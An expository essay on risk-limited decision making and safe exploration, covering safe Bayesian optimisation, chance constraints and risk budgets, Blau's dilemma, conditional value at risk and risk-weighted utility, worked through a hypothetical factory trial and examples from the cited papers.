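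1. For each setting, calculate a cautious estimate of its safety, μ(x) − β · σ(x), where β determines how cautious the estimate is.
2. Count a setting as safe if this estimate is above the required minimum.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might perform best, and those whose measurement might prove further settings safe.
4. Test whichever of these is the most uncertain.
5. Update the model, and stop when no new safe settings or improvements are possible.

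The most uncertain setting isn't always the most informative one. If measurements at that setting are very noisy, testing it may reveal little. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, instead choose the safe setting x that would reveal most about whether some other setting z is safe:

information gain = H(z) − E[H(z) after testing x]

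Here H(z) is the entropy of whether z is safe, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when yes and no are equally likely. If testing x would turn a 50% chance that z is safe into either 90% or 10%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. Without the restriction to safe settings, a learner might gain the most information by testing z itself, which could be fatal.

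If the model's assumptions hold, the user can choose a high probability that methods of this kind will never test an unsafe setting. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) also proves that the safe set must grow after a limited number of tests, unless it can't grow any further. But the learner can't cross a gap of unsafe settings, so, as *BOATS* (2024) notes, it looks only for the best setting it can reach from where it started. If the furnace were unsafe between 113 and 120 degrees but safe and more productive at 125, the company would never learn that 125 was better.

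In practice, the guarantee often fails because of β. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe know of no earlier implementation that used the value of β required by the theory (*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, 2025). Earlier implementations instead used a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, which removes the guarantee. The correct value depends on an upper limit for the "norm" of the unknown function, which roughly measures how large and irregular the function is. Engineers currently have no reliable way to derive that limit from what they know about a machine. In simulated tests, both a rule-of-thumb β and a wrong limit on the norm led to safety violations.

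Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on limits on how fast the function can change and how large the noise can be, as in the furnace example. Engineers can often estimate these limits from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Any such estimate still needs some assumption about the untested settings, because a finite number of measurements can't rule out a sudden drop between two of them.

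A wrong limit can be dangerous from the first test. If the furnace's margin stayed at 10 up to 102 degrees and then fell by 4 per degree, it would be −2 at 105, the temperature the company had calculated to be safe. The limit can also change over time, for example as the furnace wears out. To account for this, *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) subtracts an extra allowance for how much the safety function may have changed since the last step.

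### When simulations and old data can't replace a trial

A simulation or a set of old records puts nothing at risk, but it can reveal only dangers that left some trace in it. Suppose the company has records of 10,000 furnace runs, all at 100 degrees or below, and wants to know whether a seal will fail at 120. The records would look the same whether or not the seal would fail at 120, so they don't change the probability that it will, and neither would a million more runs at the same temperatures. The delivery robots' records had a similar flaw, since a robot destroyed by the crowd could not report it.

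A simulation that leaves out the seal has the same problem. If the engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the seal will fail and burn down the factory, that chance is still 1 in 1,000 after any number of successful simulated runs. For a factory worth 1,000,000, this is 20 times the break-even probability. The simulation may still help the engineers judge how productive the method is, but it can't make the trial safer.

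Modelling a danger wrongly can be worse than leaving it out. If the real seal fails at 120 degrees but the simulated one fails at 140, a program that searches for the most productive temperature may recommend that the company operate just below 140, which would be disastrous.

People are especially hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues argue that a simulation would have to predict how people change their behaviour in response to the machine, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

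Recordings of an expert also show only the situations the expert got into. If a program that imitates the expert makes a mistake, it can end up in a situation the expert never faced, where the recordings offer no guidance. DAgger, a method described in *UniIntervene++*, reduces this problem by having the expert say what to do in the situations the program gets into. This takes more of the expert's time, and the program still has to get into those situations safely.

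Existing evidence can reveal an untried danger if the same causes apply to both. Saunders and his co-authors give the example of chemists, who know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them, because they understand how similar substances behave. The company could likewise heat a spare seal in a laboratory until it fails. This would actually test the part that matters while destroying only one seal.

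## What does a cap on the probability of disaster achieve?

Even if the spare seal survives the laboratory test, the company can't be certain that the factory trial won't start a fire, so it has to decide how much risk to accept. Many engineers set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, and then look for the best plan that stays within it. This rule is a *chance constraint*. If δ is the limit, the planner chooses the plan x with the highest

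E[payoff of x], subject to P(disaster under x) ≤ δ

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). It grew out of work with Gifford Symonds for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule heating oil production without knowing how cold the winter would be. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the team first modelled the weather as an opponent that always did its worst, which seemed unrealistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but demand in a cold enough spell would exceed anything it could supply. The team therefore required only that the company meet demand with at least a specified probability.

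### How a cap differs from an average limit or a ban

Researchers in reinforcement learning often limit the average harm instead. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. If an agent incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10, its average cost is 10. This is within the budget, although the cost in one run in ten is four times the budget. A 1% cap on the probability of a cost above 25 would rule this agent out.

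*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) points out that a limit on expected cost can't guarantee a strict limit on the probability of failure. A large penalty for failure can't guarantee one either, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

A cap on the probability of disaster and a cap on expected cost are the same if a disaster can happen only once and counts as a cost of 1, because the expected cost then equals the probability. For harm that can last several steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. If that number is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. But this limit is stricter than capping the probability itself at δ. A robot with a 1% chance of entering a danger zone and staying there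 for ten steps spends 0.1 steps there on average. It meets a 1% cap on probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps is ten times the corresponding limit of 0.01.

An even stricter option is a ban, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses as a requirement that the total cost stay below a threshold with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this with a limit on average damage in a simple environment, where each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and the agent can stop the damage by moving right. If the damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy is to go left exactly five times. If the damage only has to average 5 units, the paper's policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at each step. About 13% of runs under that policy do more than twice the average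 damage.

Banning any chance of disaster is impractical for most physical machines. Ono and his co-authors note that there is usually some chance of a disturbance large enough to push an aircraft into a place it should avoid. Bordley and Pollock (2008) write in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization* that insisting on zero risk often leaves engineers with no possible design, or with one that nobody can afford.

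### Two caps on the factory trial

Suppose again that the factory trial has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fire and that a fire would cost 1,000,000. Under a cap of 1 in 10,000, the company may run the trial, which is worth about 40. Under a cap of 1 in 1,000,000, it has to use the simulation instead, which is worth 30, so the stricter cap costs it about 10 on average.

That doesn't make the stricter cap wrong. A cap implies a price for the disaster, even if no one has thought about it. By the break-even formula, a company that refuses any risk above 1 in 1,000,000 for a gain of 50 is acting as if the factory were worth about 50 million. With a cap of 1 in 10,000, it is acting as if the factory were worth about 500,000.

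A cap can also be too lenient. A trial with a 9 in 100,000 risk of fire passes the 1 in 10,000 cap, but its expected value is about −40 with the factory worth 1,000,000. If the company's managers leave the fire out of the payoffs because they think the cap has dealt with it, they will value the trial at 50 and run it.

### Risk per trial and risk over a lifetime

A cap on the risk of each trial doesn't cap the total risk. If the company runs 1,000 trials, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of losing the factory, it has a 9.5% chance of losing it.

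To limit the total, the company can set a *risk budget* and divide it among the trials. The mathematics is simple. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. As *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains, a planner can therefore replace one cap on the whole plan with a separate cap on each step, as long as the separate caps add up to no more than the total:

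δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

Here Δ is the total budget and δₖ is the share for step k. With a budget of 1% and 100 trials, an even split allows each trial a risk of 1 in 10,000. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring the risks of AI systems, includes an even split over three components of risk as well as over time, so with 100 steps, each component would get 1/300 of the budget at each step. The paper describes this as easy to do but not necessarily efficient. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) also splits part of its budget evenly, which simplifies the calculation but makes it somewhat more cautious than necessary.

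Splitting a risk budget unevenly between trials can be much better than splitting it evenly. Suppose the company allows a total risk of 10 in 100,000 across two trials. Each additional 1 in 100,000 lets it run the equipment a little harder, which adds 10 to the value of the first trial but only 2 to the value of the second. An even split adds 50 + 10 = 60. Allocating all the risk to the first trial adds 100 for the same total risk.

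Ono and colleagues built a planner that divides risk in this flexible way. In one of their scenarios, a small automated aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, visiting a scenic area on the way and avoiding a storm and a no-fly zone. Staying farther from these hazards makes the flight longer, so the planner calculates where a little extra risk shortens the route most. The passengers can also set different caps for different failures. In one version, they accept up to a 1% chance of missing part of the itinerary, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone.

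Adding up the risks can overstate the total. For 100 independent trials at 1 in 10,000 each, the sum is 1%, only slightly above the true total of 0.995%. But if all the risk comes from a single gas leak, as it might under the factory, the true total is only 1 in 10,000. The company is then using a hundredth of its risk budget and may be turning down useful trials needlessly.

The budget also has to cover a fixed period, because a company that allows itself a new 1% every January is back to taking the same small risk over and over.

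### Exploring only where the agent can probably get back

The best-known application of a cap to learning itself is Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They start from the way people learn dangerous skills. A novice flying a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground, puts it down again, and stays low enough to land safely at any moment. Moldovan and Abbeel turn this into a condition on policies. Suppose someone might recall the agent at an unpredictable time T. A policy is *δ-safe* if, whenever the recall comes, the agent can get home with an average probability of at least δ:

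E[P(return home from the state at time T)] ≥ δ

Here δ is a required probability of success, so the cap on the probability of being stranded is 1 − δ. Requiring certainty would be too strict, because there is nearly always some unlucky sequence of events that would wreck the helicopter.

The agent needs a single plan for getting home that works across enough of the possibilities. Simpler definitions don't work. A list of safe places isn't enough, because a route that is fairly safe to follow once may be fatal if the agent keeps repeating it. Knowing that some way home exists isn't enough either. If the way back is equally likely to be up or down, and the agent can't tell which, it may still get lost.

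Averaging the possibilities into one model is also unsafe. For example, a door might be either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to open it has an independent 50% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually. In reality, there is a 50% chance that the door is locked and the agent will never get through.

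Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use an estimate of the chance of return that may be too low but is never too high. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. Update its beliefs about the environment.
2. Find the best return plan and the cautious estimate of its chance of success from each state.
3. Among the exploration plans for which this estimate averages at least δ, choose the one that promises to reveal the most.
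4. Take one action and repeat.

In a small grid world, each square has an unknown height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, so it can easily trap itself. In one position, a move east has an 80% chance of being safe, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. An agent with δ = 1 never makes this move. An agent with a lower δ does, but only if δ is well below 80%, because the cautious estimate doubles the risk here.

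Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but couldn't climb anything steeper than 5 degrees. They measured what it learned by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required probability of return | Fall in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
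| No requirement | 3,214 |

No rover could be guaranteed to return in this terrain. The rover with no return requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least, so capping the risk here made exploration both safer and more informative. A rover that required a 98% chance of return according to the average model did as badly as the one with no requirement.

Among the capped rovers, however, the one that took the most risk learned the most. Whether its map justifies a 30% chance of stranding the rover depends on the value of each, which the method doesn't consider. The 30% cap also applies to each plan rather than to the whole mission. The agent replans after every step with the same δ, so a rover that survives one risky plan may follow it with another.

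*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the idea of return with the gradual expansion used for the furnace. Its agent visits a new state only if that state is safe with high probability and the agent can return from it to the states it already knew were safe.

### What a cap leaves out

The rover's designers would have to choose between 98% and 70% on other grounds, and this is a general weakness of caps. Bordley and Pollock note that engineers commonly copy the number from past projects. Those projects may have involved quite different losses, and a cap that suits a trial in a shed may be too lax for one beside a town, even if a fire is equally likely at both. Setting separate caps for separate harms, as in the flight plan, helps, but someone still has to choose each number. Conditional value at risk, by contrast, accounts for how bad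 the worst outcomes are.

A cap also treats every risk below it as equally acceptable. In Bordley and Pollock's example, one design just meets the required level of safety, while another costs a penny more and is completely safe. A planner who minimises cost subject to the cap will always choose the cheaper design, perhaps without noticing the safer one. If someone were then hurt, the company could be held liable, since product liability law may have required it to spend the extra penny.

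The factory trial has the same problem. Suppose a sprinkler costing 1 would remove the 1 in 100,000 risk of fire. It would prevent an expected loss of 10, so the company should buy it. But the trial already meets the 1 in 10,000 cap, so a company that counts only costs and gains won't buy the sprinkler.

Under this rule, no gain, however large, can justify raising the probability of disaster from the cap of 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000. An ordinary utility function would let a large enough gain make up for the slightly higher risk.

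Bordley and Pollock suggest that engineers instead maximise the probability that a design both meets its safety requirements and reaches a possibly uncertain target, such as a profit goal. An engineer using this rule would usually pay the extra penny. However, the rule treats a fire as exactly as bad as missing the target. That may be reasonable for a commercial product that fails, but not for a factory worth thousands of times more than the method it is testing.

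The cap's rigidity has one advantage. If the managers overestimate the gain from a trial by a factor of ten, their break-even probability will be about ten times too high, but the cap will not change. People excited about a project are likely to make this mistake, and the people who would suffer from a fire may not be the ones who would profit from the trial. It therefore makes sense to keep a cap as an outer limit, provided the company also counts the fire in its payoffs. The company would then buy the sprinkler and turn down the trial with a risk of 9 in 100,000.

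### Blau's dilemma

If the company relies only on the cap to account for the fire, it can also end up preferring less information. By Good's theorem, free information can't have negative expected value, but Roger Blau showed in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) that it can under a chance constraint. In his example, partial information had negative value, and perfect information was worth even less.

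Suppose acting gains 10 and the cap on the probability of harm is 5%. Acting causes harm if conditions are bad, and there is a 4% chance that they are. Without further information, the risk is below the cap, so the decision maker may act and scores 10.

Now suppose the decision maker can find out for free whether conditions are bad. If conditions are bad, the probability of harm is 100%, which is above the cap, so the decision maker can't act. They act only in the other 96% of cases, which brings the average across all cases to 9.6. Perfect information is therefore "worth" −0.4.

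Suppose an alarm detects half of the bad conditions and gives no false alarms. It goes off 2% of the time. When it is silent, the chance of bad conditions is about 2%, so the decision maker acts. The average is 9.8, and the alarm is worth −0.2.

The trouble is that the score doesn't include the harm. The right-hand column shows what happens if the decision maker counts each harm as a loss of 100:

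| Information | Score without the harm | Probability of harm | Score if the harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4% | 6 |
| Partial alarm | 9.8 | 2% | 7.8 |
| Perfect | 9.6 | 0% | 9.6 |

The decision maker takes the same actions in both columns, but the information is harmful by the first measure and clearly useful by the second. Someone whose bonus depended on the first measure would have a reason to switch off the alarm.

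The proof of Good's theorem fails here at its first step, because the decision maker's own rule can forbid the act that looked best beforehand. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes a similar effect for agents that judge each policy by its lowest expected utility over a range of plausible probabilities. Free information can be bad for such an agent if the agent has to act on it, but not if the agent may ignore it.

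The theorem holds again if the cap applies to the whole plan instead of to each decision. Charnes and colleagues had already distinguished these versions in 1972, as "total" and "conditional" probability constraints. The plan "act whatever the alarm does" has a 4% probability of harm, so a total constraint allows it. The decision maker can therefore ignore the information and still score 10, which means the information can't have negative value.

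But then the decision maker will act even when they know that acting will cause harm. The problem gets worse if the chance of bad conditions is 6%. Without information, the decision maker can't act at all. With perfect information, they can act in all the good conditions without using any of the 5% chance of harm that the cap allows. The highest-scoring plan uses all of it by also acting in five out of every six bad conditions, perhaps chosen by rolling a die, for a score of 9.9. Perfect information therefore raises the probability of harm from zero to 5%.

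Something similar happens in control software. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) found that controllers with a cap on the probability of breaking the safety rules over a whole plan would sometimes break them to lower their cost, the quantity they are designed to minimise. In the simplest test environment, safe runs had an average cost of 16.38, compared with 0.96 for unsafe ones. The paper's solution is to optimise only the performance of safe runs, so that the controller gains nothing from a low cost on an unsafe run. The average cost of unsafe runs then rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs barely changed.

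### Does the dilemma discredit caps?

Charnes and Cooper replied to Blau in 1975, in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They disputed his framing and complained that he had only hinted at his wider philosophical objections.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared caps with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of correcting a shortfall. They concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the critics had incorrectly analysed their own artificial example.

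A more precise argument followed about whether a utility function can replace a cap. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used a utility function to calculate the value of information for problems with chance constraints, and the negative values disappeared. Irving LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that the problem with the utility function was not equivalent to the original, so the absence of negative values didn't refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* gave a counterexample to one part of LaValle's argument, his claim about the form the utility function must take. Robert Nau then reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard the value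 of information is to interpret under a chance constraint.

LaValle seems to be right on the main point. In the alarm example, any penalty between 10 and 250 for the harm leads to the same actions as the 5% cap, whether the decision maker has no, partial or perfect information. But the negative values of information disappear because the penalty changes what the decision maker is maximising. Jagannathan's approach shows how to avoid the dilemma, though it doesn't show that a cap alone never produces it.

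A cap can make it look harmful to simulate before running a dangerous trial. Take the earlier case, in which only a bad method can start a fire and the overall risk is 2.5 in 100,000, and add a cap of 3 in 100,000. The company may run the trial at once and gain 50, not counting the fire. If it simulates first, an unfavourable result raises the risk to 4 in 100,000 and rules out the trial. The company then gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 40, so simulating appears to reduce its gain by 10. Once the company counts the fire, simulating first is better by 10, as before.

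## What does giving extra weight to the worst outcomes achieve?

A cap on the probability of disaster treats losing one factory the same as losing twenty, if both are equally likely. An alternative is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which measures how bad the worst cases are on average. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes CVaR as particularly popular in finance, robotics and operations research.

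### The average of the worst cases

CVaR is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of cases, where α is chosen in advance and might be 5%. The *value at risk*, or VaR, is the payoff at the edge of that fraction, defined as the smallest payoff z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least α.

*Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) illustrates the difference between VaR and CVaR with an uninsured driver who has a 7.5% chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one costing $10,000. At α = 5%, the VaR is −$2,500. The worst 5% of cases consists of the major accidents (0.5%) and some of the minor ones (4.5%), so the CVaR is −$3,250. If a major accident cost $1,000,000 instead, the VaR would still be −$2,500, but the CVaR would be −$102,250. Like a cap, VaR doesn't reflect how bad the rarest outcomes are.

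It may seem simpler to define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. That works for smooth distributions but not when a single outcome has a large probability, as in the factory trial. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev gave a formula that works in both cases:

CVaR_α(X) = maxₜ { t − (1/α) · E[max(t − X, 0)] }

Here X is the payoff and t is a candidate cut-off. The formula divides the average shortfall below t by α and subtracts the result from t. Its value is highest when t equals the VaR.

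CVaR is also the expected payoff under a pessimistic set of probabilities. These are the probabilities that make the expected payoff as low as possible, given that each outcome's probability can be multiplied by at most 1/α and the total must still be 1. At α = 5%, the maximum multiplier is 20. The driver's chance of a major accident rises from 0.5% to 10%, the chance of a minor accident becomes 90%, and the chance of no accident falls to zero. The expected payoff is then −$3,250, as before.

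### Why CVaR alone rejects the factory trial

Suppose the factory trial has a 1 in 100,000 risk of a fire costing 1,000,000, and set α at 1%. The trial has an expected value of about 40. Its worst 1% of cases includes all the fires, which make up a thousandth of that group. In the rest of the group, the method is bad and the company abandons it for a payoff of 0. The CVaR is therefore −1,000. Doing nothing gives 0 in every case, so a company that goes by CVaR alone won't run the trial.

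Maximizing CVaR would rule out the trial at a lower risk too. As long as the probability of fire p is no greater than α, the CVaR is −pL/α, which is negative for any p above zero. Even at a risk of 1 in a billion, it is −0.1. At the original risk, the CVaR would still be −1,000 if a good method were worth a billion instead of 100, because the pessimistic probabilities assign a probability of 1 to the method being bad. Even the harmless trial, which is worth 50 on average, has a CVaR of 0, the same as doing nothing.

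Petrik and Ghavamzadeh warn that CVaR ignores the mean return and can favour plans that do badly on average. They suggest mixing the two:

score = c · E[X] + (1 − c) · CVaR_α(X)

With c at one half, the trial is as good as doing nothing when

50(1 − p) − pL − pL/α = 0

With α at 1% and L at 1,000,000, this gives p = 50/101,000,050, or about 5 in 10,000,000. The mixture restores an exchange rate between gain and risk, but the risk has to be about 100 times smaller than under expected value. The exact rate depends on α:

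| Fraction of worst cases (α) | CVaR of the trial at a risk of 1 in 100,000 | Break-even probability for the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plain average) | 40 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | −100 | about 1 in 220,000 |
| 1% | −1,000 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 0.1% | −10,000 | about 1 in 20 million |

Nothing about the factory makes an α of 1% better than 10%, so choosing α amounts to deciding how large a loss to count the fire as, much as choosing a cap does. For the three values of α below 100%, the company would get the same break-even probabilities by multiplying L by 1 + 1/α and maximising expected value.

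Changing L is probably better, because CVaR also gives extra weight to losses that the company can easily afford. If the company simulates the method and adopts it after a favourable result, it gains 30 on average but has a 10% chance of losing 100. The CVaR at 1% is −100, so the equal mixture scores −35 and the company would rather do nothing. That is far too cautious for the owner of a factory worth 1,000,000. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh do see a practical advantage in measures like CVaR, because people find them easier to specify than a utility function.

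### When the worst cases favour a test

A company that uses CVaR won't always reject a trial. Suppose the old production method is about to become illegal, so the company has to switch all 20 of its factories to the new one. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the new equipment has a hidden defect that would burn down every factory using it. The company could fix the defect cheaply once it knew about it. It can either switch all the factories now or try the equipment in one factory first, which would cost 30,000 by delaying the others.

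| Plan | Expected payoff | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Switch all 20 factories now | −20,000 | −2,000,000 |
| Try one factory first | −31,000 | −130,000 |

On average, the test costs 11,000 more than it saves. But without it, a defect would destroy all 20 factories instead of one, so the test scores much better on CVaR. If losing all 20 at once would be much more than 20 times as bad as losing one, testing is the right choice, and the expected payoffs in the table are wrong because they value each factory separately.

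### Judging the risk again halfway

Trials often take place in stages, and the company can reconsider after each one. If it maximises expected value and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, it will have no reason to abandon its original plan. If it uses CVaR instead, it may have reason to abandon the plan, a problem called *time inconsistency*.

Gagne and Dayan give an example with α at 10%. An agent takes a route that has a 90% chance of paying 2. Otherwise, it must choose between a safe option that pays 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with a 90% chance and −2 with a 10% chance. At the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which it faces this choice. Its average payoff in those cases is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it gambles and 0 if it plays safe, so it plans to gamble. But if it does face the choice, the gamble pays −2 in the worst 10% of the remaining cases, so it plays safe.

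There are three ways to apply CVaR to such a sequence of choices:

- **Fixed CVaR** uses the same α at every stage. This is the version that led the agent to abandon its plan.
- **Precommitted CVaR** judges the whole plan once, at the start, and sticks to it. This is equivalent to changing α along the way. In the example, α rises from 10% to 100% at the later choice, so the agent goes by the plain average and gambles.
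- **Nested CVaR** starts from the last stage and works backwards. It replaces each later stage with its CVaR and then takes the CVaR of those numbers.

The nested version is consistent, but its caution builds up from stage to stage. Gagne and Dayan add a remote danger to their example. After the later choice, three unlucky steps in a row, each with a 10% chance, lead to a loss of 5. From the start, the chance of this is 1 in 10,000. But at every stage the unlucky step makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes, so the agent values the whole route at a loss of 5. It therefore prefers a certain loss of 4, even though the route gains 2 nine times in ten.

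The three versions also behave differently in a small simulated world, where an agent walks along the top of a grid above a pit of lava. It earns 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it gives up and leaves on the left, and loses 15 if it falls into the lava. At each step it may slip down a row, more often if it is heading right. With α at 18%, the nested agent gives up immediately. The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips. The precommitted agent keeps going even from the bottom row, although it would have given up if it had started there.

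Each version has a drawback when a trial is dangerous. A company using fixed CVaR may pay to start a trial and then stop before it learns anything. A company using nested CVaR will hardly ever approve a long trial. Precommitment can lead a company to take more risk after bad luck. If the pressure in the equipment rises halfway through, the managers should stop if continuing has become too dangerous, even if the original plan allowed for some bad cases.

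### Can an agent be cautious and still learn?

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes also makes unfamiliar options look worse, because their possible results are more spread out. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent choosing between a familiar option that had begun to fail and one it knew less about. An agent that used average outcomes switched on the tenth round, while one that considered only the worst 10% of outcomes switched on the thirteenth. They also reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a similar task. For about 40% of these people, a model with CVaR fitted better than one based on averages.

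A Bayes-optimal planner, which takes into account what it might learn and how it would use it, normally maximises its average reward. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) replaces this average with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This makes the planner cautious both about which environment it is in and about chance events within that environment. The paper treats planning as a game against an opponent who can make bad environments and bad luck more likely, as long as no complete sequence of events becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. Its algorithm samples possible futures and searches for good moves by both players.

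They tested it on two problems, running each 2,000 times. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 and may bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which averages about 91% across the possible games. In a driving task, the agent has to cross a city without knowing how slow each type of road is, and scores 80 minus the travel time.

| What the planner maximised | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: average | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: average |
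|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR at 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the driving task, the cautious planners did clearly better in the worst cases but worse on average. In the betting game, the improvement at 20% was small, about twice the statistical error. At 3%, the planner finished almost every run with its original 10, so it must have bet very little, and it gave up an average gain of almost 50 in a game that strongly favoured it.

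Rigter and colleagues also tried a planner that merged all the possible games into one average game. It was meant to protect the worst 3% of cases, but in those cases it ended up with nothing. A long losing streak is very unlikely in the average game, but in a bad game the agent keeps losing. Their main algorithm avoids this mistake, but it scales poorly to larger problems and can't handle complex priors.

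In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) describe an agent that becomes less cautious as it learns. It applies CVaR only to its uncertainty about the environment, and takes ordinary averages over chance events within that environment. They prove that the agent underestimates its future reward, on average, by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the underestimate.

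They tested this on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses slippery ice with holes in it. A player who falls in can try to climb out, and the researchers varied the chance that each attempt succeeds.

| Chance of climbing out per attempt | Best of the four values of α tested |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% |

The harder it was to escape, the more caution helped. In another experiment, where the agent repeatedly chose among ten options, the most cautious version had the lowest total regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. It avoided bad options early on, when it had little data, but took too long to find the best one.

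These results don't extend to permanent harm. Every hole in the game has a way out. Wang and Zhou also measure regret from the states the agent reaches, so falling into a permanent hole would add little to the measured regret. Their 1/√N result assumes that a steady share of the data comes from every situation. If the agent avoids an action because it looks dangerous, it gets no data about that action and stays pessimistic about it.

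### Why a cautious agent may refuse free evidence

Good's theorem shows that free evidence never has negative expected value for someone who maximises expected utility. But someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may have reason to refuse it.

An example from Petrik and Ghavamzadeh shows how this can happen with CVaR. A driver can buy a plain insurance policy for $9, or a custom policy whose terms depend on a driving test that the driver is equally likely to pass or fail. After a pass, the custom policy results in +$5 with probability two thirds and −$20 with probability one third. After a fail, it results in −$5 with probability two thirds and −$10 with probability one third. The driver uses CVaR with α at two thirds.

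Before the test, the worst four of the six results average −$10, so the driver prefers the plain policy. After either a pass or a fail, the worst two of the three remaining results average −$7.50, so the driver prefers the custom policy. A driver who sees the test result before choosing will therefore always buy the policy that looked worse before the test, and should be willing to pay up to $1 not to see the result.

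Philosophers have studied the problem mostly through Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*. List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The value of an act is then:

u₁ + r(P(u₂ or better)) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃ or better)) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², improvements count for less, so a coin toss for $10 is worth only $2.50. CVaR has the same form, where r stays at zero up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1.

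Buchak's theory allows a common pattern of preferences that expected utility rules out. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) illustrate this pattern in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* with four lotteries of 100 tickets each. The last column assumes that utility is proportional to money and r(x) = x².

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
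| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 990 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 12 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 20 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is safe, but prefer D to C because neither is safe and D has the bigger prize. No utility function for money can produce both preferences, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each choice both lotteries pay the same amount on those tickets.

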